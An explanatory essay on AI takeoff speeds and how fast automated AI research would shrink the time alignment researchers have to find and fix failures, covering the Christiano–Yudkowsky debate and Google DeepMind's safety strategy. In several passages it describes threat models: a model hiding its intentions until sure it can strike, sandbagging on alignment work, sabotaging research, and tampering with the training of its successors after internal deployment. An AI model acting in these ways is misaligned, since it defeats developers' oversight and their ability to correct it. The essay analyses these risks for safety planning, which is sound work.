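# Why empirical alignment researchers accept a fast takeoff after AI research is automated, and how it changes their plans

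## How progress can be continuous and still too fast to correct

AI alignment research tries to make artificial intelligence systems do what their developers and users intend, including systems that surpass the people overseeing them. Many alignment researchers work by experiment. They test existing models, look for how they fail, and improve their methods as the models improve. They are usually called "empirical" or "prosaic" alignment researchers, the second because they expect powerful AI to come from today's ordinary machine-learning methods.

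Empirical alignment researchers commonly expect AI to improve without sudden jumps. Yet many also accept that once AI systems do most AI research, years of progress could fit into months. Google DeepMind's safety strategy, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), lists both beliefs among its assumptions. It relies on there being no large jumps in general capability, but also plans for a runaway acceleration that would leave "very little calendar time" to notice problems and react. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher and the best-known advocate of the gradual view, still put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

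Progress is continuous if AI capability rises smoothly with computing power, data and research effort, however quickly those inputs grow. If AI systems multiply the research effort, capability can follow the same smooth curve in a fraction of the time. In *Continuous doesn't mean slow* (Planned Obsolescence, 2023), Tom Davidson, a researcher who models AI growth, expected no break in the trend, but he also expected less than a year to pass between AI that matches human experts at AI research and AI that could easily overpower humanity.

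For people who work by experiment this is an awkward thing to concede, because their method runs on time.

### Why experimenters need more than one try

Empirical alignment researchers have no proof in advance that a training method will produce a safe system. They try the method, find where it fails, look for the cause, change the training or the safeguards, and test again. The time this takes is the correction cycle. The approach relies on serious failures appearing first in fairly weak systems, where they do limited harm, and on the lessons from those failures carrying over to the next system.

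In *Misconceptions about continuous takeoff* (2019), Matthew Barnett considered an AI that behaves well during testing only because it is still weak enough for people to modify it. Developers could use extreme caution to try to ensure that no system ever lies about its intentions, or they could watch for misbehaviour and shut down such systems as they appear. Barnett thought the second approach would work only if each new AI were just slightly better than the ones before it, including the ones that monitor it. A failure would then look more like a bad software release than a seizure of power. If one system suddenly leaps ahead of everything else, its developers have to get its values right the first time.

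Shah and colleagues draw a similar conclusion for their own work. Continuity lets them test their assumptions as capabilities rise, so their methods only have to work for the next few steps in scale, and they can leave arbitrarily powerful systems for later. Developers will also probably need each generation of models to help make the next one safe. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* argues that continuity makes this more likely to work, even when takeoff is relatively fast.

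### Three questions that "fast" and "slow" run together

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from having a large effect on the world to far surpassing people. Arguments about it have long used "fast" and "slow" to mean several things at once. In *Thomas Larsen's Shortform*, Larsen, a forecaster, complains that the terms make it easy to bring in other claims unnoticed, such as that in a slow takeoff people have recognized the danger, or that alignment is much easier. It helps to ask separately whether capability increases in jumps, how long takeoff lasts, and whether one developer gains a large lead over the others.

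Progress can be fast without any large jump. Barnett's example is the generative adversarial network, an early kind of image generator. In 2014 these networks produced poor black-and-white pictures of faces, and by late 2018 they produced nearly photorealistic ones. No project along the way was far better than the previous one, because each paper made small improvements and used more computing power.

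Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has argued for decades that AI could become uncontrollable very suddenly, objects that progress can look smooth on the researchers' chart while the things people care about change abruptly. Astral Codex Ten illustrates this with an imaginary AI whose effective IQ triples every year. Somebody publishes a minor paper in the year it goes from 5 to 15, but society changes completely in the year it goes from 66 to 200. Christiano replied that he would happily predict gradual change in jobs, revenue and benchmark scores too, so his case did not depend on an obscure metric. Still, the objection shows that calling progress "continuous" means little without specifying the quantity being measured.

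The classic measure of how long takeoff lasts, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is the calendar time between artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can do roughly the intellectual work that people do, and superintelligence. Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI forecasting on the blog Planned Obsolescence, finds both endpoints hard to pin down and prefers to ask how many years of technological progress, at the old human pace, each calendar year would bring. On the fast view she describes, AI that fully automates AI research becomes vastly superhuman within months. On the slow view, the same feedback exists but takes years, because chip factories and the rest of the physical supply chain must be automated first. Many sceptics expect no takeoff at all. Christiano uses a stricter economic test, based on how quickly world output doubles. For correcting mistakes, a fast takeoff is one that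 lasts months or about a year.

The third question concerns power. Barnett points out that Western European nations used industrial technology to conquer much of the world, even though technologies such as the rifle improved only gradually. An AI developer could likewise gain a large advantage without any jump. Acceleration makes a given lead over rivals more valuable. If AI progress runs ten times faster than before, a six-month lead amounts to five years of progress at the old pace. The leader could spend those months on safety work instead, but it would have to slow down to do so.

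Barnett thought that clock time mattered less than whether a single project breaks the trend. He may be right about the balance of power between projects, but it is hard to agree with him about a method that depends on finding and fixing mistakes. Even if progress is continuous and each system is only a small step beyond the last, many steps could go by before a fix is ready.

### How automated research speeds up research

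AI research is automated when AI systems do most of the work of designing, running and interpreting the experiments that improve AI. The first effect for a company that reaches this point is a much larger workforce. Training a large model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it, so the machines that trained the model can afterwards run a great many copies. In Planned Obsolescence, Davidson estimated how many for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023. He assumed a training run of about 3 × 10^25 arithmetic operations spread over four months, or 3 × 10^18 per second. Producing one token (a word or piece of a word) takes about 10^12 operations, so the same hardware could produce three million tokens per second, enough for 300,000 tasks at ten tokens each. GPT-4 could not do an expert's work, but he argued that a later model that could would immediately give its developer an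 enormous workforce. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) give a more recent estimate in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* At running costs like today's, one leading developer's computing power could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers, compared with the thousands such companies now employ.

The second effect is that each worker can be faster. AI systems need no sleep, and a company can run fewer of them at a higher speed. Davidson suggests that instead of ten million AIs thinking at human speed, it might run a million that think ten times faster.

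The automated researchers find better algorithms, better training data and cheaper ways of running models, and use them to produce a more capable successor. That successor joins the research almost at once, because new software does not have to be manufactured, and then builds the next system. Recursive self-improvement means AI systems designing and building their own successors in this way, with little human input. Older technologies have had similar loops. For example, better chips power better tools for designing chips. Chan and colleagues think this loop would differ in how large a share of the work AI does, because people slow the loop down less as they do less of the work.

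Several obstacles could slow this feedback. Discoveries get harder as researchers use up the easy ones. The standard measure of whether progress speeds up despite this is the returns to software research, written r. When AI does the research on fixed hardware, software improvements come faster and faster if r is above 1, and more and more slowly if it is below 1. Experiments also need computing power, which does not grow just because there are more researchers. Some tasks may resist automation, and a large training run can take three months or more. Chan and colleagues judge that the feedback could overcome these obstacles, but they call the evidence preliminary and in places mixed. They add that the gains from automation have not yet reached the level that would set off explosive progress, though newer systems are probably getting close.

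### Counting the corrections

If a stretch of AI development takes two years at today's pace and a correction cycle takes six months, researchers can make four corrections in sequence. Each can build on what they learned from the one before, and a failed fix sets them back but usually leaves time to try another.

If AI research runs ten times faster than it does today, the same two years of progress take 73 days. Unless something has shortened the correction cycle, it still takes about 183 days, so developers can't complete even one cycle in that time. If they notice a failure on the first day, they have a tested fix on day 183. By then, if the pace has held, the newest models are five years of progress at today's rate ahead of the one that failed.

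AI might also speed up the corrections. If it made the cycle five times faster, each correction would take 36.5 days, so developers could make two in the 73 days instead of none. That is still half as many as they had before, and each would have to cover a year's worth of progress instead of six months' worth.

These numbers are illustrative, though the factor of 10 does have some modelling behind it: Chan and colleagues describe conditions under which a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. What matters is the ratio between the two speeds. Write P for the amount of progress in years at today's pace, C for the present length of the cycle in years, a for the acceleration factor of AI research and s for the speed-up of the cycle. The number of corrections that fit is

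(P / C) × (s / a).

With P = 2, C = 0.5, a = 10 and s = 5, developers have time for (P/C) × (s/a) = 4 × 0.5 = 2 corrections. If the correction cycle speeds up as much as progress does (s = a), they keep all four corrections however fast progress becomes. If the cycle doesn't speed up at all (s = 1), they can't complete even one correction once a exceeds 4, which is well below the 10 assumed here.

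In a real takeoff, the acceleration factor would probably climb over time, so early corrections would be easier to fit in than later ones, which is an advantage of continuous progress. Teams could also work on several failures in parallel, but not when one fix depends on the result of another. The worst complication is work that AI cannot speed up. If each cycle includes 30 days of waiting for users to run into a problem, or for a company's leadership to decide what to do about it, at most two full cycles fit into 73 days, even if all the other work takes no time. A long training run is less of a problem, because it delays the next capable model as well as the next fix.

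There is no general reason to expect correction to keep pace with AI progress. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) warns that recursive self-improvement would probably speed up AI capabilities more than technical safety research, deliberation inside the company, or society's ability to understand and respond. Whether defences keep up will depend on the kind of harm. In computer security, attack and defence are both largely digital, and Chan and colleagues think they could advance at the same rate. Their counterexample is biology, where AI might speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while a vaccine has to be manufactured and given to one person at a time.

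### What this puts under pressure

Rapid progress may first deprive developers and governments of useful warning shots, which are real failures that reveal a danger clearly enough to change what they do while recovery is still possible. Continuous progress is a reason to expect such failures, since flawed systems of moderate ability should come before flawed systems of great ability. But rapid progress leaves less time to act on them and may also hide them. Companies use their newest systems internally first, and on Cotra's fast view physical technology hardly changes while AI improves itself, so people outside the companies might see little to alarm them until late. For this reason, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, a summary of Davidson's modelling, distinguishes takeoff in what AI can do from takeoff in its effect on the world.

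Evaluations, which test models for dangerous abilities and tendencies, can also go out of date. Developers want to use the results in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. But the results are about the model they tested, and at an acceleration factor of 10, a month of testing is enough time for what used to be ten months of progress. A company can hold back the new model until the tests are done, but each month of delay then means forgoing ten times as much progress as it would today, and its rivals may not wait.

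The obvious remaining way to raise s is AI-assisted alignment research. Shah and colleagues believe that AI will eventually have to do the vast majority of the intellectual work in AI safety if safety is to keep pace. The goal is an automated alignment researcher, an AI system that does such research about as well as a human. Much of the work of improving AI is well suited to automation because success is easy to measure, such as by a program's speed or a test score. Alignment has such tasks too, but it also has many fuzzy tasks, whose results have no agreed measure of success, such as judging which research question matters. If AI is slower to master the fuzzy tasks, a will grow faster than s just when researchers need the opposite. The AI assistants may also be misaligned, and Chan and colleagues warn that such systems could corrupt the development of their successors. They regard the reliable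 use of AI to oversee AI as an unsolved problem, and report that recent generations of models have become harder to oversee.

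## Paul Christiano's gradual takeoff that may last only months

If AI speeds up alignment research as much as the rest of AI research, researchers can correct as many mistakes in a very fast takeoff as in a slower one. Christiano argued for something close to this in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, his June 2022 reply to Yudkowsky, where he also granted that AI might transform the world within months. He had defended a "slow" takeoff since 2018, but he used the word in an unusual sense.

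### How fast a slow takeoff is

In his 2018 essay on takeoff speeds, Christiano called a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year interval before it doubles over any one-year interval. At growth of 3% a year, world output takes about 23 years to double. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year requires 100%. Suppose each doubling takes half as long as the one before. A four-year doubling is then followed by a two-year doubling and a one-year doubling, so the one-year doubling ends three years after the four-year doubling does. In theory, all later doublings would take one more year in total.

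AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, compares this definition with Bostrom's scale, on which a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. A takeoff of a few months is therefore moderate on Bostrom's scale, but would almost certainly be fast by Christiano's definition.

*Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* explains that even without a sudden breakthrough, the later stages of takeoff go fastest because AI does most of the research by then.

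In 2021, Christiano put the chance of a fast takeoff, by his economic definition, at about 30%. He gave perhaps 10 to 20% to the more extreme scenario that Yudkowsky expects. His view may have changed considerably since then. In a 2026 online discussion, one participant reported that Christiano had recently given slow takeoff only a 40% chance in a conversation. If this second-hand report is accurate, he now thinks fast takeoff is more likely than not.

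### What Christiano concedes

Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022) lists reasons why building very powerful AI would, by default, kill everyone. Christiano accepted about half of it. He agreed that most people wildly overestimate how long AI will take to go from having a large impact to making the world unrecognizable. He expected this to take years rather than decades, and saw "a real chance that it's months".

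One reader found this hard to reconcile with Christiano's other forecasts, which gave a singularity only about a 15% chance by 2030 and 40% by 2040. Christiano explained that the period he meant starts only once AI has, say, raised world output by 10% or automated a significant fraction of knowledge work, and ends with a singularity or an economy that doubles every year or two. In 2022 he thought AI's impact was still very small by this standard, so the transition could be far off and still be quick once it began. If it takes only months, it is too short to include a four-year doubling, so it is a fast takeoff by his economic test as well.

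He also expected no strong technological barrier around human level. Extrapolating from existing progress, he thought that very strong AI systems would come soon after weak ones, and that AI could go from doing a tiny minority of intellectual work to a large majority over a few years.

His other concessions are a bigger problem for researchers who rely on experiments. Engineers usually solve problems by building something and fixing what fails, but companies can probably build valuable AI products without solving alignment, so Christiano did not expect this process to force them to solve it until too late. He thought researchers would have to settle some of the highest-level questions by careful reasoning, with less help than usual from experiments. He also doubted that people would agree about the danger before AI systems posed a meaningful existential risk every year, which implies that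 warning shots may come without compelling anyone to act.

At the same time, Christiano thought no current plan was particularly likely to work without a lot of iteration and modification. He would have preferred a plan that at least looked workable on paper, in case the problem turned out to be severe and emerged quickly, leaving little time for those changes.

### Why he still expects experiments to help

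Christiano agreed with Yudkowsky that developers must get alignment right on the first critical try, when a failure would be irreversible. But he accused Yudkowsky of conflating this with the claim that they can learn nothing useful from failures before then, which he thought was wrong. Researchers can test ideas against small-scale models of alignment failures, standards for understanding a model's inner workings that they can't yet meet, and theoretical questions that they can't yet answer. A company can still ignore the results and go ahead anyway. Christiano thought this made the institutional problem vastly harder but had a much smaller effect on the scientific one.

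He also denied that there is a crucial threshold at which AI becomes smart enough to improve itself. He argued that AI systems will do research much as people do and will gradually get better at it. In a comment, he proposed using the time people take to improve AI to estimate how long AI would take, which gave him "months or years, most likely years".

Gradual improvement of this kind can still accelerate quickly. In a 2021 debate with Yudkowsky, Christiano imagined AI doubling the speed of the whole field of AI research, then perhaps doubling it again after six months, and again after another three. If the pattern held, all the further doublings would happen within a year. A correction cycle that still took six months would fit into the first interval but not into the three-month interval that followed.

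Christiano answered that the cycle would no longer take six months. He expects AI systems to help in small ways, by generating ideas, spotting problems with them and suggesting changes, well before they can double the pace of AI research. By the time they can double it, he wrote, it seems they can also "greatly accelerate the pace of alignment research". He concluded that Yudkowsky was wrong to think recursive self-improvement would quickly carry developers into a lethal regime, because AI would speed up alignment as well as capabilities. He granted that this doesn't make the problem go away, since it is fair to ask why AI would solve alignment if people can't.

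### What must hold for alignment to keep pace

The phrase "greatly accelerate" doesn't imply that alignment research and AI research accelerate equally. Developers keep all their corrections only if the speed-up of the correction cycle, s, matches the acceleration of AI research, a. Even then they are no better off than before, because if alignment research is too slow to succeed at today's pace, it will still fail when both speed up equally, only sooner.

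Even if s and a start out nearly equal, they may not stay that way. Christiano told Yudkowsky in 2021 that by a doubling he meant the field's real output, after all practical bottlenecks, and the correction cycle has its own bottlenecks. Suppose a tenth of each six-month cycle, about 18 days, goes to human decisions and other waiting that AI can't shorten. If AI doubles the speed of both AI research and the other nine-tenths of the cycle, the whole cycle speeds up by a factor of 1.8, and developers keep about 3.6 of the four corrections in the earlier example. If AI speeds up both by a factor of 10, the whole cycle speeds up by a factor of only 5.3, and developers keep about 2.1 corrections. Christiano's claim is about the moment when AI doubles the pace of research, so he could be right about that moment and the argument could still fail a year later.

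AI must also be as good at alignment tasks as at the tasks that make models more capable. A critical reviewer of Christiano's list, writing for a retrospective on the forum LessWrong, found this far from obvious, because success may be much easier to specify in AI research than in alignment. Christiano believes that research in virtually every domain is much easier to check than to produce, which partly answers the objection. People could then use AI proposals that they would never have thought of themselves. His claim seems right for an attack on a model's safeguards, which either works or doesn't. It is less convincing for an argument that a training method will keep working in much more capable systems, since the most direct check is to build those systems.

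People also can't drop out of the work early. In his reply, Christiano originally claimed that AI would make human contributions to alignment obsolete well before it had a superhuman understanding of much of the world. A commenter called this a pretty high bar, and Christiano agreed that he had been wrong and retracted the claim, though he still thought that AI's contribution might be large compared with people's. As long as the work needs human contributions, how fast people work limits s.

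The AI must also be trying to help. The same reviewer pointed out that a system trained in an area with plenty of data could deliberately fail in one with little data. The AI must also be given the work. A company decides how much of its AI labour and computing power goes to alignment, and Christiano had already conceded that circumstances may not force it to choose well. Jan Leike's plan to hand alignment research to AI depends on the same conditions.

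### Yudkowsky's objections

In September 2021, Yudkowsky gave a running commentary on the 2018 essay and then debated Christiano live. He doubted that powerful AI would noticeably affect the economy in time. He argued that regulation and bureaucracy slow adoption so much that growth could stay near 5% a year until a superintelligent AI killed everyone. People could already design a vaccine in a day, he said, and the rest of the delay was bureaucratic.

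Christiano replied that he expected enormous investment well before then. He estimated that annual research spending at the time was around $100 billion for computer hardware and $10 billion for AI, and guessed that it would reach trillions. After the industry had invested that much, few big surprises like DeepMind's board-game program AlphaZero would be left for a single team to find.

Yudkowsky has a point about the economic measure, even if there is no jump in the technology. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* describes an economy with a part driven by AI and a much larger part driven by everything else. The AI part grows faster and faster but hardly affects the total until it is about to take over. The four-year doubling might then never appear, even though the technology advanced slowly.

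Yudkowsky's deeper complaint was that Christiano had inferred "a slightly worse system has almost as much impact" from "a slightly worse system comes first". An hour before the first nuclear reactor sustained a chain reaction, its builders had a reactor that almost did, but it was useless as a power source. Yudkowsky estimated that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the machinery of the human brain, but they have less than 10% of the human effect on the environment.

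Christiano had argued in 2018 that evolution never selected chimpanzees for the ability to do science, whereas developers will work to make every AI system useful, so the weaker versions should already matter. Yudkowsky answered that this shows only that AI *might* develop differently. Evolution found a small change in design that produced a far more general intelligence, so such changes exist and AI developers could stumble on one too.

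Yudkowsky made a similar argument about self-improvement, comparing it to a nuclear chain reaction. The reaction dies out if each generation of neutrons is 0.999 times the size of the last and grows if it is 1.001 times the size, so a tiny change in the system makes a huge difference to its output. He argued that, similarly, AI that is mediocre at improving itself might precede AI that is great at it by only a month. In the debate, Christiano asked why AI would overtake human researchers only once it could double its abilities in ten seconds. He thought it should overtake them as soon as it was about as fast as they are.

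This seems the better argument about the moment when AI overtakes human researchers. A reactor passes through many generations of neutrons in a minute, but a generation of AI systems takes months to develop, so AI should at first improve at a pace people can recognize. But Christiano's own sequence of six months and then three suggests that this pace won't last long.

The most important objection for warning shots is that an AI might conceal what its actions meant. If it could hide only 95% of that meaning, it would have good reason to do nothing suspicious, because it would expect people to catch it. Once it was certain it could hide everything, it would have a reason to strike. Its behaviour could therefore change suddenly even if its abilities improved smoothly. Yudkowsky expected that before this change, developers would see the system avoiding whatever they disapproved of and would probably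 congratulate themselves.

Christiano responded to this worry in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He argued that training constantly rewards impressive results, so it should select against systems that hide their abilities. He also thought researchers could study deceptive behaviour in advance. A commenter replied that training is far from a perfect optimizer and might fail to remove a hidden strategy that many powerful systems converge on. Christiano's first point also applies better to hidden abilities than to hidden intentions, because a system can do impressive work and still conceal what it would do if it could get away with it.

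The two men disagree less about how governments would respond. Yudkowsky cited the slow response to COVID-19 as a reason to expect little from governments even when the danger is obvious. In 2019, Christiano was "50-50" on whether humanity would rise to such a challenge, and the pandemic lowered his confidence.

### Smooth progress with a sudden change of pace

The LessWrong reviewer found a way for takeoff to become much faster without any jump in capability. Christiano had modelled AI progress with a curve that rises smoothly and still reaches infinity in a finite time. If x is capability and k measures how strongly capability feeds back into further progress, the curve follows

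dx/dt = kx².

The time left before x reaches infinity is 1/(kx). Christiano had also described how a new technology starts out worse than the old one, improves faster, and eventually overtakes it. The reviewer combined the two ideas by considering a new kind of AI, designed for self-improvement, that starts out behind but has a k ten times as large. When it catches up, both kinds have the same x, so x doesn't jump. But if the old kind had five years left before reaching infinity, the new kind has six months.

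The reviewer described theoretical models in which strong self-improvement arrives before AI's other abilities. If those models are right, Christiano would be wrong to treat self-improvement as an ability like any other, and developers could enter the fastest period before AI was much help with alignment. Christiano had already answered a related argument. He wrote that in large fields, people usually notice a new technology and invest in it well before it overtakes the old one, as they did with solar power and deep learning. Such notice would help, but a developer who had planned for five years of testing would now have time for only one six-month correction.

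Yudkowsky also responded to the review, objecting that it had grouped him with people who hope to solve alignment on paper. He expected neither paper solutions nor experiments on systems too weak to be dangerous to carry over to dangerous ones, and thought humanity should back off and first find ways to augment human intelligence. Another commenter accepted that progress would be gradual until AI can do research by itself, but thought it could then jump to superintelligence within months, because AI systems think so much faster than people.

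### What four years of progress have tested

In 2026 a LessWrong writer reviewed *AGI Ruin* point by point and judged that events had fit Christiano's views better than Yudkowsky's. Christiano had predicted that developers would train AI on small tasks with quick feedback and then combine those abilities in large projects alongside people. By 2026 AI companies were training and using models much like this, especially for software. Although the companies already relied heavily on AI in their own research, the writer had seen no sharp gain in capability, so alignment methods only had to carry over from one model to the next.

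This is evidence for gradual progress, and Yudkowsky made few predictions specific enough to compare with it. But it comes from a period when people still did much of the research. Christiano's claim about alignment keeping pace is about the period after AI has doubled the speed of the field and keeps accelerating it, and he thought that period might be short.

Several people who replied to the writer questioned this point. One argued that human involvement still slowed AI research, so the absence of sharp turns was unsurprising. Another thought AI had become much better at software engineering than at the conceptual work alignment needs.

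A third commenter accepted that capability would keep rising evenly but denied that danger would rise as evenly. In their example, developers test one model after another, find each fairly harmless, and feel sure they would notice if one were scheming. The next model is no bigger a step than the others. It behaves well in testing, but once the company puts it to work internally, it tampers with the training of every model after it.

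## Google DeepMind's assumption of continuity in research effort, not in calendar time

Google DeepMind has adopted a view much like Christiano's as a planning assumption. Shah and colleagues call it "approximate continuity" and apply it to progress relative to computing power, data and research effort, but not relative to calendar time.

Two of the people behind the strategy have since explained it at length. Samuel Albanie, who worked mainly on its assumptions, spoke to Daniel Filan in episode 45 of Filan's podcast AXRP, recorded just after the strategy came out in April 2025. He mostly explained what Google DeepMind would do if time ran short. Rohin Shah, the strategy's first author and the company's head of AGI safety and alignment, gave a longer interview to Wiblin, the host of the podcast 80,000 Hours, which was recorded on December 4, 2025 and released in June 2026. Shah stressed that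 he spoke only for himself, and explained why he expects the company to have years.

### When AI does the research

The hardest case for the assumption is AI that does machine-learning research as well as an expert. Shah and colleagues see a significant chance that such AI would cause a large jump in capability relative to calendar time. But it would also add a great deal of research effort, which is one of the inputs to AI progress, so capability should still rise smoothly relative to that effort. Safety planning and monitoring will probably need a lot of help from AI as well. If they get it, a jump that looks abrupt by date will look more normal relative to the work done to prepare for it.

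Suppose a company's researchers normally need a year to achieve some gain in capability, and automation lets the company do the same research in five weeks. Capability plotted by date would suddenly rise much faster, even though capability plotted by hours of research would keep its old slope. A safety team that still works at human speed has to plan by date, because it would have only five weeks to prepare for a gain that used to take a year.

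The argument's claim about capability is hard to dispute, but its claim about safety doesn't follow from the rest of the argument. The safety claim is a hope about how developers will use their AI.

Yudkowsky argued in 2013 that feedback loops in AI design could produce the equivalent of a jump in calendar time. Shah and colleagues agree, and differ from him only on whether progress is continuous relative to research inputs. They don't claim the acceleration is certain. Economists are divided, and estimates of the returns to software research don't settle the question. In surveys since 2016, most AI researchers gave at least about even odds that technological progress would become more than ten times faster within five years of machines outperforming people at every task. However, the median respondent gave only a 20% chance of explosive growth within two years of that point.

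### Which surprises the plan can absorb

Shah and colleagues don't need perfect predictions, but surprise improvements must not be too large, too frequent or too general. An improvement would be too large if a model went from incapable to reliably capable of a task in a single step. A partial jump worries them less because the harms they have in mind require carrying out complex plans reliably. Frequency matters because a company can launch a crash effort after an occasional surprise but can't work that way all the time. Generality matters because a model that suddenly improves at one narrow skill will probably still be held back in real tasks by its other weaknesses.

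The condition about frequency becomes harder to meet as research accelerates. If each year of progress at today's pace brings one serious surprise, a tenfold acceleration would bring one about every five weeks. Capability would be just as continuous relative to research effort, but a two-month crash effort to deal with one surprise would not finish before the next one arrived.

The evidence for continuity dates from early 2025, and some of it comes from other technologies. Grace and colleagues searched history for sudden progress and found several cases in which some measure suddenly advanced more than it would have in a century at its earlier rate. Grace judged such jumps to be rare, given how widely they had searched. Shah and colleagues suggest this is because thousands of people working on a problem split it into many parts, so when one part has a breakthrough, the others still limit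 overall progress.

For AI itself, Google DeepMind relies on scores that combine many tasks. Owen found in 2024 that such scores could be predicted to within 20 percentage points for models trained with ten times as much computing power. Gadre and colleagues predicted average error on 17 tasks to within one point from models that used a twentieth of the computing power. Ruan and colleagues found a common factor, something like general competence, in the results of many model families on eight standard tests. This factor rose smoothly as computing power grew 100,000-fold.

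Performance on individual tasks improves less smoothly. Researchers have reported many "emergent" abilities, which are absent in small models and appear in larger ones. On most of these tasks the jump was no more than 50 points, and Shah and colleagues found only a few cases where a model went from chance to above 90%. GPT-3 did so on a set of mathematical word problems, and GPT-4 on a test chosen to be hard for language models. In both cases computing power had grown about tenfold or more between models, so a developer that increased it in smaller steps might have predicted the jump.

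Some jumps may also come from how researchers score a test. If a task has ten steps and a model's reliability on each rises from 80% to 95%, its chance of getting all ten right rises from 11% to 60%. Researchers who score only whole tasks will see a leap, even though progress on each step was modest. Shah and colleagues are right not to take too much comfort from this, because whole tasks are often what matters, and researchers may only think of the smoother measure after the leap has surprised them.

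Google DeepMind also describes a case in which the inputs hardly change. Someone outside the company might find a new way to prompt a model or connect it to tools, which would suddenly give users abilities that nobody had tested for safety.

Smooth progress gives less warning in calendar time when research accelerates. Shah and colleagues cite estimates that the computing power used in the largest training runs grows about fourfold a year, and that every eight months better algorithms double what a given amount of computing power can achieve. Together, these trends increase effective computing power about 11-fold a year. If Owen's result also holds for effective computing power, developers can now forecast broad test scores almost a year ahead, to within 20 points. At an acceleration factor of 10, the same forecast would reach about five weeks ahead.

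Later evidence mostly supports gradual progress, but it doesn't quite test the assumption, because it tracks progress over calendar time rather than against research effort, which is much harder to measure. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, joint work with the research organisation Epoch AI, combines many tests into one capability score. Shah told 80,000 Hours that these scores rose roughly in a straight line by release date from 2020 to late 2025, and that he would look for an intelligence explosion by watching for that line to bend upwards. Epoch AI's own analysis, *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, does find a bend. With data to December 2025, the best score on its capabilities index grew about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. According to an Epoch AI update of September 2026, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so progress seems to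 have sped up once and then held steady. The strategy allows for this, since it assumes nothing about pace in calendar time.

### What the plan takes from continuity

Shah and colleagues think it plausible that by 2030 AI will match the top 1% of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks. They therefore want "anytime" measures, which a developer can add quickly to its existing training process, so that the company has at least something to put in place if takeoff comes early. Their strategy leaves out slower, more fundamental research. It uses AI to help people judge a model's answers, trains the model on cases where it fails, and monitors and restricts what the model can do in use.

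Because Google DeepMind expects to see new abilities coming, it also defers work on some risks until there is better evidence, including those from superintelligence and from AI that edits its own internal parameters. Deferring this work saves effort on problems that may never arise, and safeguards are easier to design once people know how a dangerous ability works. But someone has to notice when a deferred problem is no longer remote.

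One deferred risk shows how quickly that can happen. A model might learn so much while running that its goals drift from the ones it was trained to have. Shah and colleagues set this risk aside partly because AI seemed poor at learning new concepts on the spot, citing ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles designed to be easy for people and hard for AI. In July 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation verified a score of 97.5% on the original version (*Claude Opus 5*). Solving puzzles doesn't show that a model's goals will drift, but one reason for thinking the risk was distant disappeared within about 15 months.

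The plan also depends on gradually handing most safety research to AI. Shah and colleagues expect risk to be higher during this transition, because people will have to make decisions quickly and check research they didn't do themselves. They hope an aligned AI will help align its successor, and do it better than people would, which they call bootstrapping.

The strategy has two lines of defence. Developers first try to train an aligned model, and in case they fail, they also use monitoring and security to stop a misaligned one from doing severe harm. Shah and colleagues point out that only the first allows bootstrapping. Good security might prevent a misaligned model from causing a catastrophe, but nobody could rely on the model to do its best at alignment research, and sabotage of novel research would be hard to detect. So even if the second line of defence worked as intended, the company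 could still lack the safety labour it needs to keep pace.

### A footnote about drastic acceleration

In a footnote, Shah and colleagues count a sufficiently drastic acceleration as a jump because it would have much the same implications. They include only acceleration relative to computing power, research effort and data, not acceleration relative to time.

Defining continuity relative to research effort is consistent, and it means that an intelligence explosion wouldn't refute the assumption. But Google DeepMind counts drastic acceleration as a jump because of its consequences, and a team with five weeks to respond instead of a year faces those consequences whether progress is measured against research effort or calendar time. Continuity in research effort lets developers predict roughly what is coming, but it doesn't give them time to prepare.

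Elsewhere they state the missing condition. They expect to foresee the deferred risks "as long as we accelerate safety and security research in parallel". Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers, 50 of them in safety, and needs a year for some gain in capability. The safety team then has 50 researcher-years to prepare for it. If AI makes the rest of the research ten times faster and the safety team doesn't change, the team has only five researcher-years. To get back to 50, the company must give the team AI labour equivalent to another 450 researchers. Even that may not be enough, since a larger team can't always finish a long experiment sooner.

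Shah and colleagues expect capability and safety research to speed up at similar rates in the near future. Both require coding experiments, building datasets and producing the feedback used in training, and AI is beginning to help with these tasks. They find it hard to predict which kind of research will speed up more in the longer run. If capability research does, they say developers may need to invest more in applying AI to safety, but they leave how to do this to future work.

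Filan asked Albanie how anyone could test and adjust if capabilities advanced quickly in calendar time, since running experiments and thinking about the results both take time. Albanie answered that the company would carefully measure how good its models are at research and keep estimating how far ahead its existing safeguards would hold. As progress sped up, it would have to reassess the risks and replan more and more often. Filan imagined doing this every three days, then every day and a half, and asked whether AI systems would have to do much of the work. Albanie agreed that in a fast scenario this was "a fairly foundational component".

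This seems to clash with the strategy's statement that it isn't mainly aimed at automating safety research. Albanie explained that the company has a mixed portfolio for now, which would concentrate on automation if AI development accelerated. He also said that progress would have to stop if the company couldn't make a convincing safety case for the next step, and he thought it highly plausible that making this case would become the bottleneck. His answer is more persuasive than the footnote because it allows for safety research falling behind, as long as the company notices and waits.

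### Why Shah expects years

Shah believes that an intelligence explosion will probably happen, but he doubts that it will be very abrupt. He told 80,000 Hours that the first AI systems able to automate AI research will probably be very expensive to run, perhaps more expensive than people. He pictures systems that are not very capable and compensate by reasoning at enormous length, exploring many dead ends that a person would avoid. Progress would then accelerate as AI became cheaper than people. Davidson's estimate of an immediate, enormous AI workforce assumed that each worker would be cheap. If Shah is right, the workforce will grow over several years, and safety researchers will get some use out of it before progress is fastest.

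He also thinks people confuse better tools with more researchers. In the growth models he relies on, progress keeps accelerating when it produces more minds that can have ideas. AI that only writes excellent code is more like the microscope, a tool that helps existing researchers. He said chip designers are probably ten times as productive as they were two decades ago, because software now does most of the detailed work, yet chips have kept improving along the same trend. So a tenfold gain in researchers' productivity needn't mean an acceleration factor of 10.

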